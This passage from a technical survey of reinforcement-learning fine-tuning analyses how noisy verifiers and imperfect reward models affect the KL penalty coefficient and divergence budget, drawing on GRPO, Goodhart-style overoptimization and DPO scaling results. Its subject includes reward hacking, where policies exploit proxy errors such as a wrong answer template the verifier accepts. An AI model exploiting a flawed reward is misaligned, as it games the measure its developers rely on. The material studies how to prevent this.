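The constant f is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best. Dividing the rest by J, which must be positive, leaves

expected true reward − (c/J) × KL

This matches the aim when c/J = β, so **c = β × J**.

A noisier verifier therefore needs a smaller coefficient. Random flips shrink the average reward gap between correct and wrong responses from 1 to J, while the penalty per nat stays the same. Leaving c at β is equivalent to training on a perfect reward with a coefficient of β/J, which is twice as large when J = 0.5. For example, suppose the reference model solves a prompt 30% of the time and β = 0.5. Under a perfect reward, the optimal policy solves it 76% of the time. With J = 0.5 and the same coefficient, it solves it only 54% of the time, and halving the coefficient to 0.25 restores the 76%. Weak evidence should move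 a Bayesian prior less, but this is not a reason for a heavier penalty, because the flips already weaken the evidence by shrinking the reward gap.

The derivation concerns averages, but random flips also make each sample less informative. Rescaling the observed reward to (observed − f)/J gives the right average but increases the variance. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, the true reward has a variance of 0.25. The rescaled reward has a variance of 0.51 when f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, and 99 times the true variance when f = 0.4 and n = 0.5. A smaller coefficient restores the training target but does not restore the precision of each update, so a trainer may also need more responses per prompt or a lower learning rate.

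### GRPO's normalization changes the factor

Random flips also change the standard deviation by which GRPO divides rewards. Write σ for the standard deviation of the true reward and σ̃ for that of the observed reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that flips multiply the reward's gradient by J × σ/σ̃, so this is also the factor by which to multiply β. With f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, for which J is 0.7, the matching coefficients are:

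| Policy's success rate on the prompt | Matching coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23β |
| 10% | 0.56β |
| 50% | 0.70β |
| 90% | 0.47β |
| 99% | 0.17β |

On very hard or very easy prompts, nearly all the variation in the observed reward comes from the flips, and dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the useful signal further. No single coefficient is right for every prompt, or for one prompt throughout training. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, has a factor of exactly J everywhere.

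Normalization also cancels the obvious correction, which is to subtract f from every reward and divide by J. The group mean and standard deviation change with the rewards, so GRPO's advantages stay the same. A trainer has to lower the coefficient or replace the standard deviation instead. *Noise-corrected GRPO* replaces the standard deviation, estimating the variance of the true reward by subtracting the variance that the flips add from the variance of the rescaled rewards.

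### Persistent Gaussian error calls for a larger coefficient

A learned reward model usually gives the same response the same score each time, so its errors don't average out. Gao and colleagues describe a simple case in which the model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, fixed for each response. Responses with very high scores then tend to score that high partly because of the noise. Gao and colleagues call this effect *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it.

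Suppose that, across the reference model's responses, the true reward and the error both have Gaussian distributions, and that the error averages zero. Define

R = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

The expected true reward of a response, given its proxy score, is then

mean + R × (proxy score − mean)

The optimal policy reweights responses by proxy score alone, so the same relationship holds for its averages: the expected true reward is a constant plus R times the expected proxy reward. The aim becomes

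R × expected proxy reward − β × KL

Dividing by R gives the expected proxy reward minus (β/R) × KL, so **c = β/R**. Since R is below 1, a less reliable reward now needs a larger coefficient. This is because persistent error makes the proxy overstate the true differences between responses, whereas random flips made the observed reward understate them.

For example, let both variances be 1, so that R = 0.5, and let β = 0.5. Tilting the reference with coefficient c raises the mean true reward by 1/c and gives a KL divergence of 1/c² nats from the reference. Leaving c at 0.5 raises the true reward by 2 units, with a divergence of 4 nats. Multiplying that divergence by β gives a penalty of 2 units, so the net gain is zero. Doubling c to 1 raises the true reward by 1 unit, with a divergence of 1 nat and a penalty of 0.5, so the net gain is 0.5.

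This calculation only rescales an existing trade-off. If drift itself does no harm, β is zero and so is β/R. In the example, increasing drift from 1 nat to 4 doubles the gain in true reward, and further drift would raise it again. Persistent Gaussian error on its own therefore justifies no penalty. Gao and colleagues likewise note that, in their model, the true reward would always rise with the proxy if this were the only kind of error. In their experiments the true reward eventually fell, so some other kind of error must have been present. To find where the true reward peaks, a developer has to fit curves to such experiments.

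Under the Gaussian assumptions, a reward model's pairwise accuracy determines R. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to relate accuracy to the true reward lost in training. For two responses drawn at random, the standard formula for correlated Gaussians is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π

An accuracy of 90% gives R = 0.90 and raises the coefficient by about a tenth. An accuracy of 75% gives R = 0.5 and doubles it, and 65% gives R = 0.21 and multiplies it by nearly five. These conversions are rough because human labels contain errors, which lower the measured accuracy. They also require test pairs drawn at random from the reference model.

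They also require the error to be independent of the true reward. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) allows the two to be correlated. With covariance C between them, R becomes

(variance of true reward + C) / (variance of true reward + variance of error + 2C)

The expected change in true reward for each extra point of proxy reward is always positive if the true reward varies more than the error does. Otherwise it can be negative. For example, with a true variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers the expected true reward by a quarter of a point, so the best policy is the untrained reference. Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, can make the proxy useless even when divergence from the reference is limited.

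### Persistent verifier errors put a ceiling on accuracy

Now suppose a verifier always gives the same response the same verdict. On one prompt, 30% of the reference model's responses are correct and accepted, 2% are wrong but accepted, and 68% are wrong and rejected. The reward is 1 for accepted responses and 0 for rejected ones, so the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted response by exp(1/c) before rescaling. Correct and wrong accepted responses therefore keep their ratio of 30 to 2.

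| c | Correct | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.0% | 2.0% | 68.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 52.6% | 3.5% | 43.9% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 72.8% | 4.9% | 22.3% | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 90.2% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 0.95 |
| Approaching 0 | 93.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 1.14 |

Accuracy can reach at most 30/32, or 93.75%. At that point every accepted response has 1/0.32 times its original probability, so the KL divergence is −ln 0.32, or 1.14 nats. Accuracy rises at every step as the penalty loosens. The verifier's errors limit how far it can rise but don't make it peak and then fall, because a pass-or-fail reward can't score a wrong response higher than a correct one. In the earlier example of responses A, B and C, the judging model scored a wrong response higher than a correct one, so loosening the penalty eventually did harm.

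If drift has a price of its own, persistent errors again raise the coefficient. Let P be the verifier's precision and m the share of rejected responses that are correct. Moving one unit of probability from rejected to accepted responses gains P − m units of true reward, so c = β/(P − m). In the table's example, that is 1.07β. The verifier from the earlier audit example, which accepts 95% of correct responses and 2% of wrong ones, shows how much the kind of error matters:

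| Reference success rate | c if errors are redrawn | c if errors persist |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93β | 1.07β |
| 10% | 0.93β | 1.20β |
| 1% | 0.93β | 3.09β |

These figures are for an objective without GRPO's normalization. The error rates are identical in both columns, so a trainer who knows only J can't tell whether to raise or lower the coefficient. Running the verifier twice on the same responses would reveal errors that are redrawn on each run, but most rule-based checkers and test suites are deterministic, so their errors persist.

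### Gradient training need not keep the ratio

The ratio of 30 to 2 holds at the exact optimum, but ordinary gradient training can depart from it. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, a *logit*, for each response. A response with a probability of 2% is sampled 20 times as often as one with a probability of 0.1%, so its logit gets about 20 times as much reinforcement and its probability grows by a larger factor.

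Rad and colleagues derive a criterion for this effect. Among responses with equal expected reward, a response gains share if its current share exceeds the sum of all the squared shares. If the 30% consists of 300 different correct responses at 0.1% each, and the 2% is a single wrong template, then the template has 6.25% of the accepted probability and each correct response has 0.31%. The sum of squares is 0.7%, so the template grows, every correct response loses share, and with enough training the template takes over. If the 30% is instead a single way of solving the problem, that method takes over and the wrong template disappears. A real network shares its parameters across responses, so neither outcome follows directly. Rad and colleagues also note that a *natural gradient*, which corrects for how often each response appears, would cause no systematic drift in the ratio.

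The reference penalty therefore has an effect that the formulas for c don't capture. Without a penalty, every split between accepted responses earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't favour the ratio of 30 to 2. Any positive coefficient makes that ratio part of the unique optimum and pulls the policy back towards it. However, Moya and colleagues point out that a KL penalty bounds how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. A policy could raise the wrong template from 2% to about 46% with the same KL divergence of 1.14 nats.

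*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, an experiment on faulty code tests, offers some evidence on natural errors of this kind. The share of false positives stayed flat in two model families, including in a run continued to twice its original length, and drifted down in a third. If the ratio is constant, the share should stay roughly flat. In other training runs, however, accepted errors grew until they dominated.

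### The sign of J sets the direction of learning

Rad and colleagues ask whether redrawn errors change the outcome of training or only its speed. They track b, the policy's probability of giving a wrong response to a prompt, over many small GRPO updates.

After normalization, a correct response has an average advantage of J × b/σ̃ and a wrong one has −J × (1 − b)/σ̃, so the gap between them is J/σ̃. The gradient step changes the logit of b in proportion to that gap times b(1 − b). Converting the change in the logit to a change in probability multiplies it by b(1 − b) again. The result is

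rate of change of b = −η × (J/σ̃) × [b(1 − b)]² × G

Here η is the learning rate and G is a positive number, at most 2, that is larger when a few ways of answering hold most of the probability. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether b rises or falls. If J is positive, b falls towards 0; if J is negative, b rises towards 1; and if J is zero, b has no tendency to move. Rad and colleagues call the case of positive J "rate, not fate", because noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up. PPO-style clipping doesn't alter this result when the steps are small. A prompt that the policy never solves stays unsolved, since there are no correct answers to reinforce.

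Compared with a perfect verifier, learning is slower by a factor of J × σ/σ̃, the same factor as in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. (Rad and colleagues print the ratio of speeds as 1/J, but their equation and their example, in which J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps, both imply J.)

An experiment tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python. Training used 10,239 problems, with eight responses per prompt and 1,410 updates, and validation used 594 problems. A program ran tests on each response and then flipped the verdict at random with fixed probabilities. Training had no KL penalty, and each result is the average of five runs. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

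| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The threshold at J = 0 is clear, but the claim about where training ends up is not settled, because every noisy run was still below the clean one when training stopped. The collapse at J = −0.1 is also much larger than the gains at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses exceeding the length limit may have contributed, since they received zero reward whether or not they were on the right track, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

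The two runs at J = 0.3 differ because σ̃ differs. According to the formula, at a success rate of 12.8%, the run with only false negatives starts at 52% of the clean run's speed, and the run with only false positives starts at 23%. Rad and colleagues instead cite their result for late training, in which the error rate falls as 1/t² without false negatives and as 1/t with them, where t is training time. By that result, the run with only false positives should have done better, but it did worse.

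The speed formula is only a rough guide. It gives about the same starting speed for the run at J = 0.7 and the run with only false negatives, yet the run at J = 0.7 gained nearly twice as much. A likely reason is that the verifier in the other run, which rejects 70% of correct responses, initially accepts only about 4% of all responses. Nearly three-quarters of groups of eight would then contain no accepted response, and the model would learn nothing from them.

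On prompts that the policy usually solves, the formula reverses the order and makes false negatives more harmful than false positives. This may help explain why other experiments give conflicting results. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and averaged three seeds. Its benchmark score was 48.4 with clean rewards, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested every combination of five false positive rates and five false negative rates, and found that neither kind of error was consistently worse. With 50% false positives and 5% false negatives, the best unit-test reward was 0.878, and swapping the two rates raised it to 0.896. With 50% false positives and 15% false negatives, it was 0.886, and swapping the rates lowered it to 0.860. Most of that paper's results come from a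 single seed.

### A fixed penalty turns delay into a lower endpoint

With a KL penalty, Rad and colleagues add a second force to the equation:

−β × b(1 − b) × (logit of b − logit of b₀)

Here b₀ is the reference model's probability of a wrong response, and the logit of b is ln(b/(1 − b)). The reward pushes b away from b₀ and the penalty pulls it back, so training settles where the two balance. For any β above zero there is exactly one such point, and it is stable:

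- If J is positive, the balance lies between 0 and b₀, and approaches 0 as β shrinks.
- If J is zero, it is b₀ itself.
- If J is negative, it lies between b₀ and 1, and approaches 1 as β shrinks.

When the penalty is strong, the distance from b₀ is proportional to J/β. A penalty therefore prevents complete collapse under a misleading verifier, but the policy still ends up worse than the reference, and a stronger penalty only reduces the difference. These qualitative conclusions are more reliable than the exact balance point, because the equation uses an ordinary gradient for the reward term and a natural gradient for the penalty term. Its balance point is therefore not the tilted reference that maximizes the usual objective.

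A different calculation reaches a similar conclusion. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, treats GRPO as a series of rounds, each of which finds the optimal policy for the advantages computed from the last. With a perfect verifier, the success rate settles at a value that depends on β and is always above the reference model's. *Noise-corrected GRPO* adds random flips:

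next success rate = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) × exp(−J/(β × σ̃)))

Here p₀ is the reference model's success rate, and σ̃ depends on the current success rate. As long as J is positive, the policy still improves on the reference, but if β is unchanged, its final success rate is lower than it would be without noise. For example, with β set to 2 to make the effect visible, a policy that starts at a 30% success rate settles at 54% with a perfect verifier and at 47% with f = 0.1 and n = 0.2. Multiplying β by J × σ/σ̃ would remove the difference.

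The two papers therefore agree. Random flips delay learning when there is no penalty, but under a fixed penalty they weaken the reward, so the penalty balances it sooner and more training doesn't help.

### Random flips under a penalty in practice

*Noise-corrected GRPO* also reports training runs with random flips and a fixed β of 0.01. The main runs used Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with five responses per prompt, ten passes through the data, no PPO-style clipping and one fixed seed. The "corrected" runs rescaled the reward to (observed − f)/J. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test problems.

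| J | f | n | Qwen3-0.6B | Corrected | Llama-3.2-1B | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

Accuracy falls steadily with J, as the theory predicts for a fixed β. The corrected runs also test c = β × J indirectly, because dividing the reward by J in Dr. GRPO is equivalent to multiplying the coefficient by J, apart from a scaling of the gradient that the Adam optimizer largely cancels. All ten corrected runs in the table beat their uncorrected counterparts.

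The size of the effects doesn't fit this explanation, however. With β at 0.01 and J at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model solves a prompt 5% of the time, the optimal policy would solve it more than 99% of the time. Nearly perfect accuracy should therefore be possible at this β even with the noisiest verifier, yet the clean run with Qwen3-0.6B reached only 74.3%. These policies were far from their theoretical optimum, and the penalty is unlikely to account for most of the loss. Slower learning and noisier updates are more likely causes.

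Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. On MATH, a harder set of problems, flips with f = 0.3 and n = 0.4 lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 27 points but Llama-3.2-3B's by only 0.2, although J and β were the same. In a shorter test of 50 updates with Llama-3.2-1B, restoring PPO's clipping raised the accuracy of uncorrected runs by 5.7 to 6.8 points. Gupta and Joshi conclude that part of the measured loss from noise may come from the training setup. Removing a handicap can't explain why three of the corrected Llama-3.2-1B runs beat the run with perfect rewards.

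Variation between runs is another problem. With standard GRPO and a real reward model, one uncorrected run reached 76.5%, while a run that rescaled the reward but kept the usual normalization reached 72.8%. That 3.7-point gap is as large as many of the reported gains, even though normalization makes the two training signals practically identical.

None of these experiments varies β. *Noise-corrected GRPO* leaves noise-aware regularization to future work. A direct test of c = β × J would need a β large enough to affect the endpoint, training long enough to reach it, and several seeds at each combination of β and J.

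## Choosing a divergence budget for a learned reward model

Persistent Gaussian error alone gives no reason to stop training, but in practice the true reward eventually falls. The best evidence on when comes from experiments that track the true reward as the policy drifts, and the curves fitted to their results can be used to calculate the divergence budget K.

### How the true reward rises and falls

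Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2022. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human graders, because paying people to grade every checkpoint would have cost too much. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, with best-of-n selection and with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

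Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true reward closely followed two formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data separately for each method, and are unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. a sets how steeply the true reward climbs at first, and b sets how soon it turns down. Gains are measured in standard deviations of the gold score.

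The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement-learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after trying several alternatives. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small drift, but a version without that flaw extrapolated worse.

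### Calculating the best budget

The best budget is where the gain stops rising. For best-of-n, the gain's slope is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b × ln d − b, so the gain peaks when ln d = a/b − 1. The budget in nats is d².

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Best distance d | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Best budget K | a²/(4b²) | exp(2a/b − 2) |
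| Gain at the best budget | a²/(4b) | b × exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the best budget | 7.4 times the best budget |

With a = 1 for reinforcement learning and b = 0.5, the best budget is e², or about 7.4 nats, and the gain is 1.36. If b is 0.8 instead, the best budget is only 1.6 nats and the gain is 1.03. Training to 7.4 nats with this worse reward model would leave a gain of 0.54, about half the gain at 1.6 nats.

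This supports a tighter limit for a less reliable reward and gives a rough idea of how much tighter. For optimal policies, β equals the slope of the proxy reward against KL. If the proxy reward grows in proportion to d, the square root of the KL, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues saw at large distances, then β is inversely proportional to d. Cutting the budget from 7.4 to 1.6 nats therefore means about doubling β.

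A trainer can estimate a and b by having people or a trusted judge score a few checkpoints from a pilot run. Dividing each gain by d gives a − b × ln d, a straight line in ln d. Suppose the gain is 1.00 at 1 nat and 1.31 at 4 nats. At 1 nat, d is 1 and ln d is zero, so a is 1.00. At 4 nats, d is 2, so b = (1.00 − 0.655)/0.693, or about 0.5, and the best budget is again about 7.4 nats. If the second gain were 1.20 instead, b would be 0.58 and the best budget 4.3 nats. Because an 8% error in one measurement can nearly halve the estimated budget, the pilot run should continue until the true reward has visibly started to fall.

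In reinforcement learning, the gain changes fairly little near the best budget. Half the best budget still gives 95% of the maximum gain, and twice the best budget gives 92%. The difference widens with larger errors, as a quarter of the best budget gives 85% and four times the best budget gives 61%. A trainer who is unsure should therefore choose the smaller budget.

All of this assumes that drift is harmless in itself. If each nat of drift is as bad as losing 0.05 units of true reward, the best budget for a = 1 and b = 0.5 falls from 7.4 to about 3.5 nats.

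### What moves the peak

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger proxies allowed more drift. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was nearly the same for every proxy, while b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Lambert writes that with larger proxies the true reward peaks later and declines more gently, and interprets the curves as showing that reinforcement learning uses about ten times as much KL as best-of-n.

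More preference data also raised the peak and reduced the decline after it, although a and b did not follow a clean curve. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't help. The held-out loss, which is 0.693 for random guessing, was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different ones. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of data. If that held generally, a trainer could estimate the budget from the held-out loss before training the policy.

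Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started from a higher level, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and true scores was also similar.

The KL penalty acted like early stopping. At a given KL, penalized runs reached a higher proxy score but no higher true score, so Gao and colleagues ran their other experiments without a penalty. They warned that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, which matters because they mostly used PPO's defaults. They also could not explain why PPO's clipping, which limits divergence indirectly, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

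Some evidence suggests that how a policy diverges from the reference matters, as well as how far. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of gradually relaxing the penalty. One resets the reference model to the current policy after each stage. The other keeps the original reference and uses β/i in stage i. If every stage reached its optimum, the two methods would produce identical policies, because i successive tilts by exp(r/β) multiply to exp(i × r/β). But on a summarization task, resetting did better than using β/i, and also better than using a small β from the beginning. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

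### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on preference pairs. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), solves the tilted-reference formula for the reward and treats β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the policy's implicit score. Training then raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. Overoptimization can still occur, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit.

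Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which don't train a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. As KL increased, the win rate rose and then fell. In runs with loose KL limits, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

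The reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. Win rates like these can show that there is a peak, but not which formula a trainer should use to locate it.

Unlike in the earlier experiments, policy size had a strong effect here. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This makes sense because the policy is also the reward model, so a smaller policy is a weaker reward model. Penalizing length, which DPO tends to exploit, changed the trade-off but did not remove the decline.

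Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the preference data constrain the policy. Suppose there are three possible responses, equally likely at first, and the data contain two comparisons of the first and second, with opposite results. Any policy that gives these two responses equal probability minimizes the DPO loss. Such a policy could give each of them half the probability, or give nearly all of it to the third response, which nobody has judged.

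### How much drift the preference data can support

The budget should presumably grow with the amount of preference data, but the original experiments gave no formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Every possible response has an independent Gaussian true reward with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a random share p of the responses relevant. The trainer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and may drift K nats from the reference, which knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain is then at most

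σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Ignoring constants, the attainable gain grows as the square root of K or of ln M, whichever is smaller.

The proof establishes the two limits separately. For the limit from drift, it uses a standard inequality that relates the averages of one quantity under two distributions to the KL divergence between them. Because the reference's choice is independent of the rewards, the inequality bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

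The limit from data arises because M comparisons can include at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data give no information about other responses, so their expected reward is the average. The policy can therefore at best choose the best of about 2pM responses, and the best of that many Gaussian draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) in expectation.

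Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this bound. They pick √(2M) responses and compare each with every other, which takes about M comparisons and gives their complete ranking. The policy then draws e^K of the relevant ones at random and returns the highest-ranked. Its KL divergence is at most K nats, and the gain grows as √K until the ranked responses run out. Noisy comparisons lower the constant but not the rate of growth.

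Based on these results, they advise setting K to about ln(pM). A hundredfold increase in data would then support about ln 100 = 4.6 more nats. With p = 1, going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the bound on the reward gain by only about 29%.

The theory determines the budget less precisely than this advice suggests. In the construction that comes close to the bound, gains stop at a divergence of ln(p√(2M)), which is about half of ln(pM) when M is large. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, these values are 6.7 and 12.6 nats. A hundredfold increase in data raises the stopping point by only 2.3 nats. The trainer also can't measure p directly.

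### Testing the formula

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. The smaller datasets used fewer prompts, down to two, with 600 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a fixed model and selected among them by best-of-n or by reweighting with the tilted-reference formula. They recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any setting and fitted curves to the results at ten values of M.

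The table shows R², the share of the variation in peak reward that each curve explains, for four of the ten combinations tested. In the noisy datasets, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

| Proxy, labels and method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
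| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The peak clearly grows far more slowly than M or √M. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is weaker. With exact labels, the difference was statistically significant for the two larger proxies, but for the 0.6-billion proxy it was not significant in any setting, and with noisy labels ln M fitted slightly better.

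These fits describe the peak's height, not the KL at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the budget advice. Best-of-n with 8,192 responses reaches only about 8 nats by the usual formula, whereas ln M for the largest dataset is 12.6. The experiments also used the gold reward to pick the best setting, which a trainer can do only with trusted labels, and they involved no policy training.

The match with the theory is also somewhat surprising, because the theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses it doesn't include. If that were strictly true, there would be no gain on the evaluation prompts, whose responses were all new. Real reward models are useful because they generalize, and p is only a rough stand-in for that ability. It is safer to treat the formula as an empirical regularity than as an explanation of how reward models learn.

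### Why the true reward falls instead of levelling off

Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than ln(pM) risks overoptimization. This does not follow from their theorem. Their ideal proxy scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparison data. For any policy that relies only on those data,

expected true reward = expected proxy reward

A larger budget never lowers the best achievable proxy reward, because the best policy under the smaller budget is still allowed. With this proxy, so long as that holds, the expected true reward never falls either. Gains level off once the data run out, and additional nats of divergence then neither raise nor lower the expected true reward.

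The observed fall must therefore come from a proxy that departs from this ideal. The ideal proxy gives an average score to any response the data provide no information about. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, it would give C about 0.6, the reference model's average true reward, and loosening the penalty would favour A. The judging model instead gave C a 2. A reward model trained in the ordinary way has no built-in tendency to score unfamiliar responses near the average, and it can be confidently wrong about them.

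Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the fall mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimization pushes responses outside the range where the proxy tracked the truth. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. They interpret b as mostly reflecting this failure, and the gap between a and the proxy score's initial slope as reflecting ordinary noise.

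The amount of data alone is therefore not enough to locate the peak. Under the theory, ln(pM) is roughly the point beyond which further divergence stops helping even with an ideal proxy, so it is a ceiling on the budget. A real reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses may require a much smaller budget. Ensembles and uncertainty penalties are meant to bring the proxy closer to the ideal by lowering scores where the reward model's estimates are uncertain.

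### Why an accurate reward model can still be a poor teacher

Choosing the most accurate reward model and giving it the largest budget can fail. One reason, given by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, is that learning depends on *reward variance* as well as on how the model ranks responses. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are for responses that the current policy is likely to write. If those scores are nearly equal, the gradient is tiny and training makes little progress, even if the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

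The researchers tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and treated ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. Five proxy reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking exactly but compressed its scores. The researchers put all the reward models on a common scale so that differences in units would not affect the comparison.

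The squeezed model had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. It improved the true reward much more slowly than proxies with variances of 0.31 to 0.63, although those proxies ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy increased the true reward faster than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general.

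Variance also depends on the policy, so no reward model is best for every starting point. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models and found that the best one differed between policies. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in proxy reward but, because it was inaccurate, not the largest rise in true reward.

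A reward model's accuracy matters more as training goes on. When the policy was trained on proxy rewards, the true reward stopped improving sooner and could then fall. More accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less KL. Variance therefore mainly affects how quickly a run uses its KL budget, while accuracy affects how much true reward it gains per nat. A reward model that improves the policy quickly but is less accurate can work well for a short run and still be a bad choice for a long one.

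### Later tests with trained policies

Newer experiments with trained policies confirm the rise and fall, including for rewards that differ from the original reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). In a medical run, scores on the training rubric and on a separate gold standard rose together until about step 240. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the policy was worse than at step 240. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

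In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether new preference data allow a larger KL budget. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO for four rounds, usually with eight random seeds. Before each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new responses from the latest policy, and they trained a new proxy on the labels. In the first round, the true reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, as long as each round restarted from the original policy, the true reward stayed positive even at high KL, however they combined the data. Training the proxy on all the data collected so far worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

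Gao and colleagues had predicted a benefit of this kind. If a and b stay the same and distances add up across rounds, k rounds give a total gain of

d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

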